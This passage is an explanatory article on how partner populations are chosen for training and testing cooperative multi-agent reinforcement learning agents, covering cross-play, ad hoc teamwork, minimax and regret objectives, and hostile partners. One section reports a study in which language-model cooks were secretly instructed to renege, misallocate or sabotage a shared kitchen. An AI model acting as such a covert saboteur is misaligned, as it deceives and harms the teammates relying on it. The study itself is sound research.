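# Choosing partner models for training and testing cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

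## What it means to cooperate with an unknown partner

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and in the fully cooperative case they all receive the same reward. Researchers usually train the members of a cooperative team together. But after deployment, an agent may have to work with another company's robot, old software that nobody can change, or a person. Its score with its training teammates is a poor guide to how well it will do with these new partners. A cooperation score is always specific to the partners involved, so whoever trains or tests an agent has to decide which partners to use.

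The *ego agent* is the agent being trained or tested. A *partner* is an agent that the ego agent must work with but does not control. Some papers call it a teammate, co-player or background player.

### Two cooks, two routines

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) turned the video game Overcooked into a test of coordination that much later work has adopted. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, then plate and serve it. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points. One of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a corridor that loops round a central counter.

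Suppose one laboratory trains a pair of cooks that always circle clockwise, and another trains a pair that always circle counterclockwise. Both pairs serve soup reliably, and neither direction is better. If one cook from each pair is then put to work with the other, they meet head-on and may block each other until time runs out, because neither has ever needed to step aside. Carroll and colleagues observed a similar problem when their agents worked with people. The agents stuck to one direction for a given part of the job, ran into people who had no such preference, and kept running into them until the person gave way.

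Each cook has a *policy*, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action or to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. A *best response* to the counterclockwise cook is any policy that earns the highest return with it, which here means going counterclockwise too. *Self-play* is play between policies that trained together or between copies of one policy, while *cross-play* is play between policies that trained separately. The direction of travel is a *convention*, one of several ways to coordinate that work only if both sides choose the same one.

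To measure how much performance drops with an unfamiliar partner, researchers run the same training algorithm several times from different random seeds and pair agents from different runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. The results of S training runs go into an S-by-S table, where the entry in row i and column j is the return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the average cross-play score. For Coordination Ring, *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 214 in self-play and 96 in cross-play over ten runs. In Cramped Room, a kitchen with few good strategies, the averages were 259 and 257.

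Another game that comes up often in this literature is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. Players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to build five colour stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank. That is too little information to play well, so good teams read extra meaning into hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a team that hints only at playable cards, so that any hint also means "play this".

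In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food. Each agent and each food item has a level, and agents can pick up an item only if the combined level of the agents lifting it from adjacent cells is at least the item's level. When an item's level is higher than any single agent's, two or more agents have to choose the same target and lift it at the same time.

### Why self-play agents failed with people

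Self-play had already produced superhuman players of chess, go and poker, which are two-player zero-sum games. Bard and colleagues point out that equilibrium policies in such games are interchangeable, and that each guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner blunders.

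Carroll and colleagues then tested the idea on 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Some agents had trained by self-play, some within a population of other agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human play. The model was crude because the team had only about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Agents trained with it still beat the other two types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the team guesses this was because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated human could not do.

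Another possible explanation is that training with a model of human play helps because the model is erratic and exposes the agent to more situations, and that its resemblance to a human hardly matters. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, but Gessler and colleagues have since found considerable support for it. They collected game states from pairings among ten agents, then had each agent begin its self-play episodes from those states. No two agents ever trained together, so they could not settle on a shared convention. Average cross-play scores still rose, from 138 to 193 in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where self-play reached 200, and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit.

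Much of the trouble in Overcooked therefore came from agents landing in unfamiliar positions, and less came from clashing conventions than the two-cooks story suggests. This result is limited, because a gap of 71 points between self-play and cross-play remained in Coordination Ring, and the practice states came from the same group of agents that later served as test partners. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original game was a poor test of coordination and built OvercookedV2, a harder version with hidden information in which cooks must sometimes work out a convention during the game.

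Self-play does not have to produce incompatible conventions. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave self-play agents a strong bonus for keeping their actions random during training, and obtained the best Hanabi score then known for cross-play between training runs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer programs and revise them using only self-play results. On one OvercookedV2 layout, the score of ordinary self-play agents drops from 172 to 36 when they are paired with agents from other training runs, while the score of programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 drops from 200 to 196. Coding agents had the best cross-play score on all six layouts. This is a large advance, though Chirra and colleagues regard good cross-play between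 runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research traditions study unfamiliar partners, and they disagree about where the partners come from.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperating with unfamiliar partners without coordinating beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field, with the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or knows first aid. The designer controls only one agent in the team. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a task and a team at random from a pool, removing a random member, and putting each candidate in the vacant place. The candidate with the higher total score over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

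Stone and colleagues (2010) require every teammate in the pool to be *competent*, meaning that for every task, at least one team drawn from the pool and including that teammate has an expected score that reaches a minimum threshold. An agent that works well with a single companion and ruins every other team would meet this condition. Stone and colleagues rule out such agents by separately assuming that everyone's goals are "perfectly aligned". *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shortens the two conditions to "competent and non-adversarial", which is a fair reading of the 2010 paper, though the phrase does not appear there. In practice, somebody still has to pick the threshold, and aligned goals are hard to verify from behaviour.

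Later work usually describes the pool as a *population*, a finite set of partner policies, with a *partner distribution* that gives the probability of drawing each one. For example, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) paired an ego agent with a new Overcooked partner in each episode. Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 time steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. Partners reserved for testing are called *held-out partners*. The ego agent could not see the waiting times, but it could decide which job the partner did. Agents with a memory outscored agents without one, presumably because they could judge a partner's speed from its earlier actions.

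*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *zero-shot coordination* for cooperating at first meeting with partners trained independently with the same algorithm. The designer therefore chooses how both sides learn, and looks for an algorithm whose separate runs will be compatible. Many papers now use the term more broadly, for any first meeting with an unfamiliar partner, including a person.

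Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a lever game to distinguish doing well with partners trained by self-play from zero-shot coordination. Two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles arbitrarily on one of the nine. If the ego agent's partners are trained this way, and each of the nine levers is equally likely, its best response is to pull any of the nine, for an expected return of 1/9, or about 0.11. Pulling the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing, because these partners never pull it. But if both players follow an algorithm designed for zero-shot coordination, they can both pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and get 0.9 every time. An agent that pulled one of the other nine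 levers with such a partner would get nothing.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that two parties using the same algorithm may share high-level ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code. Most experiments are less strict and vary only the seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, which trains a policy to withstand random swaps of interchangeable options such as the nine equal levers. They wrote 22 variants of the code and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own training partners. In Yokai, a cooperative card game, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, so varying only the seed seems adequate for this algorithm in this game.

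### Three ways to sum up a score over partners

An ego agent gets a separate return with each partner, so comparing two agents means reducing each agent's returns to one number. V(π, σ) denotes the expected return when the ego agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy σ.

- *Average return* is the mean of V(π, σ) over partners drawn from a partner distribution.
- *Worst-case return* is the lowest V(π, σ) over all partners in a stated set.
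- *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret over all partners in a stated set, where *regret* is the return a best response would earn with σ, minus V(π, σ).

The policy with the highest average return across partners also has the lowest average regret. Regret is a best response's return with a given partner minus the ego agent's return with that partner. Wang and colleagues point out that the best response's return does not depend on the ego agent's policy, so subtracting it shifts every candidate's average by the same amount. Worst-case return and worst-case regret can favor different policies, because the partner with whom an agent earns least need not be the one with whom it falls furthest short of the best possible return.

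*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. The ego agent plays A or B, its partner plays C, D or E, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

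Let the ego agent play A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Its expected return is p with a partner that plays C, 1 − p with one that plays D, and −1 with one that plays E. The worst-case return is therefore −1 for every value of p, so a careful policy and a careless one get the same score. Worst-case return is also no use for training because, as Lauffer and colleagues observe, an adversary rewarded for lowering the ego agent's score will always play E, and the ego agent cannot improve the result by changing its behaviour.

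A best response to C earns 1, so the ego agent's regret with C is 1 − p. Its regret with D is p. But its regret with E is zero, because even a best response to E earns −1.

| Ego agent's policy | Worst-case return | Regret with C | Regret with D | Regret with E | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B with equal probability | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

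Worst-case regret is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 0.5. Partners that randomise among C, D and E cannot push it any higher. No policy brings it to zero, because no single policy is a best response to both C and D. The even mix gives up half of what an informed agent could earn. If the two play ten rounds and the partner never changes its action, the ego agent can do better by using the even mix in the first round, noting the reward, and matching the partner from then on. With C or D it expects 9.5 out of a possible 10.

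Comparing policies by average return gives a third answer or none, depending on how likely each partner is. If C, D and E are equally likely, every policy averages 0. If their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, always playing A averages 0.3, the even mix 0.2 and always playing B 0.1. Always playing A then has the highest average, even though it fails completely with D. Choosing it on that basis is sensible if the probabilities describe the partners the agent will really meet, but reckless if they are invented.

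This game makes regret look slightly better than it is as a measure. E drops out of the calculation only because no agent can do well with it. Regret would stay high with a partner that cooperates with its own training teammate, which it recognises by some *handshake*, and sabotages everyone else.

If E is instead removed from the set altogether, worst-case return is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Stone and colleagues' competence test would exclude E at any threshold above −1, and so does the rule Lauffer and colleagues adopt, that a partner's policy must be a best response to something. Worst-case return can then be used to rank the policies, and it is highest at the same even mix, so the two worst-case measures agree. If D is also removed, always playing A is perfect by every measure and there is no reason to hedge. The payoffs are the same throughout, so these differences come only from which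 partners are in the set.

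## Preparing for the worst mix of partners in a fixed population

In the game with partners C, D and E, the policy with the best average return depended on how likely each partner was, and a designer may not know those probabilities. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) avoid guessing them by letting an adversary choose the distribution over a finite population of partners. The adversary can pair the ego agent with its most difficult partner in every episode, but it cannot change how any partner behaves.

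### The Melting Pot protocol

Their test comes from Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent environments. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that each agent is part of every other agent's environment. A new set of co-players is therefore a new test, and training the co-players takes far less work than designing a new game.

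A *substrate* is the map, objects and rules of a test. A *background population* is a set of agents that fill some of the player slots, and the two together make a *scenario*. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but they never see the background population beforehand, and their agents cannot learn during the test. The agents under test are the *focal* players. Their score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal players only.

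Leibo and colleagues imagine a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it. Scenarios therefore mix focal and background players in different proportions. Focal players are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. In universalisation mode, copies of one policy fill every place, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

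Villin and colleagues describe a scenario by how many copies of the ego agent are playing and which partners fill the remaining places. A two-player game with ten partners has eleven scenarios, one with each partner and one in which the ego agent plays with a copy of itself. Below, V(π, σ) is the average return of the ego agent's copies when they follow policy π in scenario σ.

### Partners with different preferences

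A worst case over a population means little if all the partners behave alike. To get some variety, Villin and colleagues trained partners with different reward functions. In a two-player game, a partner's training reward at each step works out as

r_own + (1 − λ) × r_other

The team drew λ at random between −0.2 and 1.2 for each partner. A partner with λ = 0 gives both players' rewards equal weight, and a partner with λ = 1 counts only its own. If λ is above 1, the partner loses a little whenever the other player earns something. The paper calls λ the level of prosociality, although higher values make a partner more selfish. To model risk aversion, the team multiplied the resulting reward by δ, a number between 0.1 and 2, whenever that reward was negative.

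While training as partners, the cooks received 20 points for delivering a soup themselves and one point for putting a tomato in the pot. Neither reward is negative, so δ matters only when λ is above 1, which is true of one partner in seven on average. The kitchen partners therefore probably differ less in attitude to risk than the description suggests.

Partners learned in groups of two to five and played only within their group, so that different groups could settle on different conventions. The training and test populations each had ten partners, produced by the same procedure with different random seeds, so the held-out partners were new but similar in kind to the training partners.

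### A guaranteed minimum

Let β be a distribution over scenarios, and let V(π, β) be the average of V(π, σ) under that distribution. The *maximin* problem is

max over π of [ min over β of V(π, β) ]

The solution to the maximin problem is the policy with the highest expected return when the adversary picks the worst distribution over scenarios for each policy. Expected return is an average across scenarios, so it cannot be lower than the return in the worst one. The adversary can therefore do no better than to put all the probability on that scenario, so solving the maximin problem is the same as maximising worst-case return over the population.

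In reality, the mix of partners does not depend on which policy the designer picks, and the designer does not know the mix. Villin and colleagues therefore ask whether it matters who chooses first. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and any randomised policy is equivalent to picking one of them at random before the episode. The expected return is a weighted sum over a finite table, with deterministic policies as rows and scenarios as columns. The designer sets the row weights, and the adversary sets the column weights. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a *value*, an expected return that both sides can secure whichever commits first.

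So there is a policy π\* and a distribution β\* such that

V(π\*, β) ≥ V(π\*, β\*) for every β

Whatever the true proportions of these partners, the expected return of π\* will not fall below that number. A policy trained for a uniform mix also has a lowest expected return, but its training does not optimize that minimum. The argument comes from *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), where the adversary chooses among environments instead of partners.

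### When a partner with little to offer decides the policy

The guarantee can have a downside. In a small example, the ego agent chooses between policies X and Y, and its partner is either P or Q.

| | Partner P | Partner Q |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 2 | 4 |

If the ego agent plays X with probability p, its expected return is 2 + 8p with P and 4 − 4p with Q. Under a uniform distribution over partners, the average is 3 + 2p, which is highest when the agent always plays X. The maximin solution makes the two returns equal, at p = 1/6, where both are 10/3. A best response earns 10 with P and 4 with Q, so the regrets are 8 − 8p and 4p. The larger regret is minimized when the two are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 8/3.

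| Rule | Probability of X | Return with P | Return with Q | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, uniform distribution | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Maximin return | 1/6 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The adversary's best distribution, for both return and regret, puts 1/3 on P and 2/3 on Q. Under that distribution X and Y both earn 10/3, so every mixture of them is a best response, including always playing X. An agent trained only against this distribution could therefore end up with any of these policies, so training has to find the policy and the distribution together.

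The ego agent can earn at most 4 points with Q, yet the maximin policy gives up nearly 7 of the 10 points available with P to do better with Q. The problem gets worse as the best payoff with Q shrinks. If Y earns only 1 with Q, the maximin policy always plays Y, giving up 8 points with P to gain 1 with Q. It would do the same if Y earned 0.01 with Q. The minimax-regret policy instead plays X more often as Y's payoff with Q falls, with probability 8/9 when Y earns 1 and more than 99% of the time when Y earns 0.01.

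A partner like E is the extreme case, because every policy earns the same with it and the ego agent learns nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues refer to "absurd solutions" and switch to regret for this reason. Villin and colleagues offer a choice between using regret and requiring the population to be *non-degenerative*, meaning that in every scenario at least two policies earn different returns. They describe this condition as a restriction to "reasonable behaviors". The condition is very weak, since a partner with whom the best policy gains only 0.01 satisfies it and can still determine the maximin policy.

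Regret takes a lot of compute to calculate, because it requires a best response to every scenario. Minimizing worst-case regret can also stop an agent from learning where it could still improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that once an agent reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing cases where regret can fall no further, and learning stagnates in all the others. Their refined objective lets the agent keep learning in those other cases without raising its worst-case regret.

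### Partners outside the population

The guarantee so far covers only partners in the training population. To extend it, Villin and colleagues define a distance between two partners: add up the differences between their action probabilities in each state, and take the state where the total is largest. Suppose every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner. The worst-case return of π\* with the new partners is then higher than

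(its worst-case return with the training partners) − εT²R/2

where T is the number of time steps and R is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The corresponding allowance for regret is εT²R. The square of T appears because a small change in a partner's behaviour affects the immediate reward and also the chance of reaching each later state, and these effects accumulate over the episode.

The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In the first experiment below, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and R is 5, which gives an allowance of 11.25 points. The worst-case return in training was only 3, and returns in that game can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a 100-step episode where each soup earns 20 points, ε would have to be below 0.0002 to keep the allowance under the value of one soup. Nothing stronger can be guaranteed for average return, because all the new partners might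 resemble the worst of the old ones.

### Finding the policy

To solve either problem, Villin and colleagues use gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts the policy and the distribution in small steps:

1. Start with a random policy and a uniform distribution over scenarios.
2. Play the current policy in every scenario, or in a sample of them, and estimate its returns.
3. Shift probability towards the scenarios with the lowest returns, or with the highest regret in the regret version, and correct the result so that the probabilities still sum to 1.
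4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises its average return under the distribution from step 2.
5. Repeat from step 2. At the end, pick one policy and its distribution at random from those produced along the way.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that this process converges to a nearly stationary point when there are finitely many scenarios and the policy's action probabilities can be adjusted separately for every possible history. At such a point, small changes to the policy no longer help much, but better policies may exist elsewhere. The proof does not cover neural networks. It also does not cover scenarios with several copies of the ego agent, because the copies all change at once. Villin and colleagues work around this by having the ego agent play with older versions of itself.

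### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

The first experiment is small enough for exact calculation. Two players play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Of the nine training partners, one always cooperates, one always defects and one plays at random. The other six adapt to the ego agent. Two play tit-for-tat, which copies the ego agent's last move, and two do the opposite of that move. In each pair, one partner opens by cooperating and the other by defecting. Of the remaining two, one cooperates until the ego agent defects, and the other defects until the ego agent cooperates. All six adapt by fixed rules, so the guarantee covers them too.

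The test population was 512 random variations on these nine, all within a distance of 0.5. Villin and colleagues compared their two methods with training on a uniform distribution, with self-play, and with fictitious play, in which the ego agent's partners are earlier versions of itself.

| Training method | Average return, training | Worst-case return, training | Worst-case regret, training | Average return, test | Worst-case return, test | Worst-case regret, test |
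|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform distribution | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

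On the training partners, each of the first three methods scores best on the measure it was meant to optimise, as the theory predicts. But the maximin policy gets its 3 points by mostly defecting. The adversary put all the probability on the partner that always defects, so the policy never learned how to respond to a partner that cooperates, and its worst-case regret is higher than that of random play.

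In this game, no policy can keep the same worst-case return with less regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To earn 3 points with a constant defector, a policy must defect in the first round and keep defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such a policy will therefore defect against each other throughout. Each copy earns 3 points instead of the 12 it would have earned from mutual cooperation, which gives the regret of 9 in the table. Another policy could still improve the average by responding better to partners that cooperate.

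The steady worst-case return of 3.00 on the test partners is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because defecting in every round earns at least 3 points with any partner. The maximin policy's average on the test partners is probably high for a similar reason. Random variation makes partners less responsive, and with an unresponsive partner, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round. Defecting scores well because the measure counts only the focal players' returns. Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording the background players' returns, to see whether the agents under test are harming them.

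### Results in the kitchen

The second experiment uses Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, which has tomatoes instead of onions and shows agents only part of the kitchen. Villin and colleagues trained neural-network agents with memory for up to 40 million steps in two kitchens, Circuit and Cramped, with three random seeds for each method. The adversary chose a random scenario 5% of the time to keep its estimates up to date. The table combines results from both kitchens.

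| Training method | Average return, training partners | Worst-case return, training partners | Average return, new partners | Worst-case return, new partners | Average return, Melting Pot partners | Worst-case return, Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
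| Uniform distribution | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Fictitious play | 129.9 | 0.2 | 152.2 | 16.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |

Maximin training did best throughout, even on average return with the training partners, where it beat uniform training by 57 points. The best response to a uniform mix has the highest possible average on that mix, so uniform training must have stopped well short of it. In the Circuit kitchen, uniform training left the agent with almost no reward in at least one scenario. Villin and colleagues think maximin training's shifting distribution works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concentrating on difficult partners helps an agent learn, but much weaker evidence that worst-case return is the right goal.

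With new partners, the maximin agent's worst-case return fell from 225 to 66, or from about eleven soups to about three, even though the same procedure produced these partners. The two worst-case methods were also indistinguishable with the new partners, scoring 66.0 and 65.1 with standard errors of 6.8 and 16.0. Reweighting a population cannot add behaviour that is missing from it. In *PopGen* (2026), which also scores agents with their worst held-out partner, larger populations were more diverse and raised the worst-case score. Self-play agents scored zero in Overcooked with their worst partner, as did agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an ego agent with a population of self-play agents.

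*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the partners behind the last two columns. Every kitchen has a skilled chef and a semi-skilled apprentice, which is the same agent at an earlier point in its training. Every kitchen except Forced also has a partner that never moves, and an agent can pass the test with that partner by doing the whole job alone. In the Forced kitchen, neither player can serve a dish alone, so every agent would score zero with a motionless partner.

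The original Melting Pot agents did much worse on these tests, with average returns between 79 and 102, although they had trained for 25 times as many steps. But Villin and colleagues gave their agents an extra point in training for each tomato put in the pot. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the original agents' low scores to the lack of such a reward. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the partner distribution and how much to the extra reward.

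### Hostile and faulty partners

All of these partners were at least trained to cook, and some real teammates will be worse. Software updates go wrong, machines break down, and attackers take over accounts. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) prepared teams for such failures with a method called RADAR. Each agent has a protagonist version, which works for the team, and an antagonist version, whose reward is the negative of the protagonists' reward. In each phase of training, RADAR randomly chooses a new proportion of the team to be antagonists. It improves the protagonists in one phase and the antagonists in the next.

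Phan and colleagues tested cooperation by replacing half the team with cooperative agents from other training runs, and tested failure by replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the team with antagonists from other runs. They used two predator-prey games and two simulated factories, where agents must reach a series of machines without getting in each other's way. RADAR had the best worst-case performance in three of the four settings and matched ordinary cooperative training in the smallest predator-prey game. It also had the best cooperation score in the 16-agent factory, but its cooperation score was slightly lower in the other three settings. All the test agents came from variants of RADAR, which may have favoured it.

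M3DDPG, an older method in which each agent treats all the others as adversaries, did worst in every setting on both measures. Phan and colleagues explain that an agent trained this way gets almost no reward to learn from if it cannot do the task alone. Such extreme pessimism therefore failed even as preparation for the worst case. Training with an unrestricted adversary has given poor results elsewhere too.

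Few misaligned teammates would oppose the team at every step. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied subtler cases in a four-player version of Overcooked with a chat channel. All four cooks were instances of GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model from March 2026. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one cook had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways:

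- The *Reneger* agrees to do one job and then does another.
- The *Misallocator* does useful work, but takes over jobs that belong to others.
- The *Disruptor* leaves half-prepared food on out-of-the-way tables.

Teams served an average of 7.4 soups without a misaligned member, 6.3 with a Misallocator, 6.0 with a Reneger and 4.7 with a Disruptor. The Disruptor was also the most damaging when Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from Google and Alibaba. Teammates singled out the misaligned member in at least 88% of episodes with each type, so noticing it was rarely the problem. Teams recovered most clearly from the Reneger. In 61% of episodes with a Reneger, a single message named the culprit and described what had gone wrong, compared with 31% for the Disruptor, whose damage shows up several steps after its cause.

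Heo and colleagues also tried prompting the other cooks to identify and confront whoever was causing a breakdown. This helped against the Disruptor but cut the output of healthy teams by 37.5%, because cooks mistook ordinary delays for misconduct and interrupted each other to complain.

| Average soups served | No misaligned member | One Disruptor |
|---|---|---|
| Milder prompt | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Stronger prompt | 5.0 | 4.8 |

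The choice of prompt resembles the choice between X and Y. The stronger prompt has the higher worst-case return, 4.8 soups against 2.7. The milder prompt has the lower worst-case regret, because its largest loss relative to the better prompt in each column is 2.1 soups, against 3.0 for the stronger prompt. On average return, the stronger prompt is better only if more than about 59% of teams contain a Disruptor. These figures are rough, since Heo and colleagues report an average of 4.7 soups in one analysis and 2.7 in another for teams with a Disruptor under the milder prompt. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

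### When hostile partners are the right test

Hostile or faulty partners belong in a test if the agent is likely to meet them, or if a single bad outcome would be very harmful. Villin and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot, where the aim is to keep casualties as low as possible. The test also has to let a good agent outscore a bad one, which is impossible if an attacker with no limits reduces every agent's score to zero. In the four-agent factory, antagonists can block the entrance, so Phan and colleagues worked out the best result still possible and compared their agents with it.

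If the concern is one kind of harm, it may be better to limit that harm directly than to maximise worst-case return. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, with warehouse robots in mind. Their algorithm starts with a set of candidate policies, a record of past interactions and a list of possible teammate types. It keeps the candidates that satisfy a limit, such as one on collisions, at a chosen level of confidence, and returns the one with the highest expected return. If no candidate passes, it reports that there is no solution. A weakness of this method is that its user must know in advance which types of teammate are possible.

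Testing with hostile partners does not measure how well an agent cooperates with a willing stranger. Stone and colleagues' definition of ad hoc teamwork excludes saboteurs because it assumes aligned goals. An agent can also do well with hostile partners without coordinating with anyone. For example, a cook that makes every soup alone can cope with a partner that never moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects is safe with every possible partner, but two such players earn only a quarter as much as two cooperators would. Neither result is evidence that an agent could adjust to a willing partner with different habits, such as a cook who circles the kitchen the other way.

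## Training partners to be incompatible, and the sabotage that follows

To test whether an agent can adjust to willing partners with different habits, a designer needs partners whose habits really differ. The easiest way to get them is to train many agents and rely on chance to make them different. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a method called *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP).

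In FCP, 32 agents first learn Overcooked by self-play, each from a different random seed. The designer saves a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. The ego agent then trains with these 96 copies, which no longer learn. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the three copies of each agent differ in skill.

Strouse and colleagues also tried FCP with only the fully trained copies, and with fully trained copies whose neural networks varied in size and in whether they had memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens.

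| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The less skilled copies made the biggest difference. Without them, training with 32 different seeds prepared an agent poorly for playing with a model of a human. This fits Gessler and colleagues' later finding that self-play agents in Overcooked struggle largely because they end up in unfamiliar positions, which less skilled partners often create. A third of FCP's training partners were untrained agents too, so the last row is less impressive than it looks.

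In a study with 114 people, teams with an FCP agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred FCP agents to every alternative. One alternative had trained with a model of human play, but that model was weak because it learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen.

FCP does not train its partners to differ from one another. Strouse and colleagues warn that covering enough strategies in a more complex game might require an unrealistically large population.

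### Different behaviour, same response

A larger population of partners doesn't help if the same response works best with all of them. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two agents who earn a reward by meeting at landmark A or landmark B. An ego agent that trains only with partners who walk to A, even by different routes, learns to go to A and fails with a partner who heads for B. Rahman and colleagues call the differences between two partners *superficial* if one policy is a best response to both.

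Some methods reward partners for choosing different actions or following different paths, and these methods can produce superficial differences in large numbers. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a small game to isolate the problem. Two players each make three moves, left or right, without seeing each other's moves. They can score in two ways:

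- In the easy convention, the first player's opening move and the second player's final move are both left. The other four moves don't matter.
- In the hard convention, those two moves are both right and the other four are all left.

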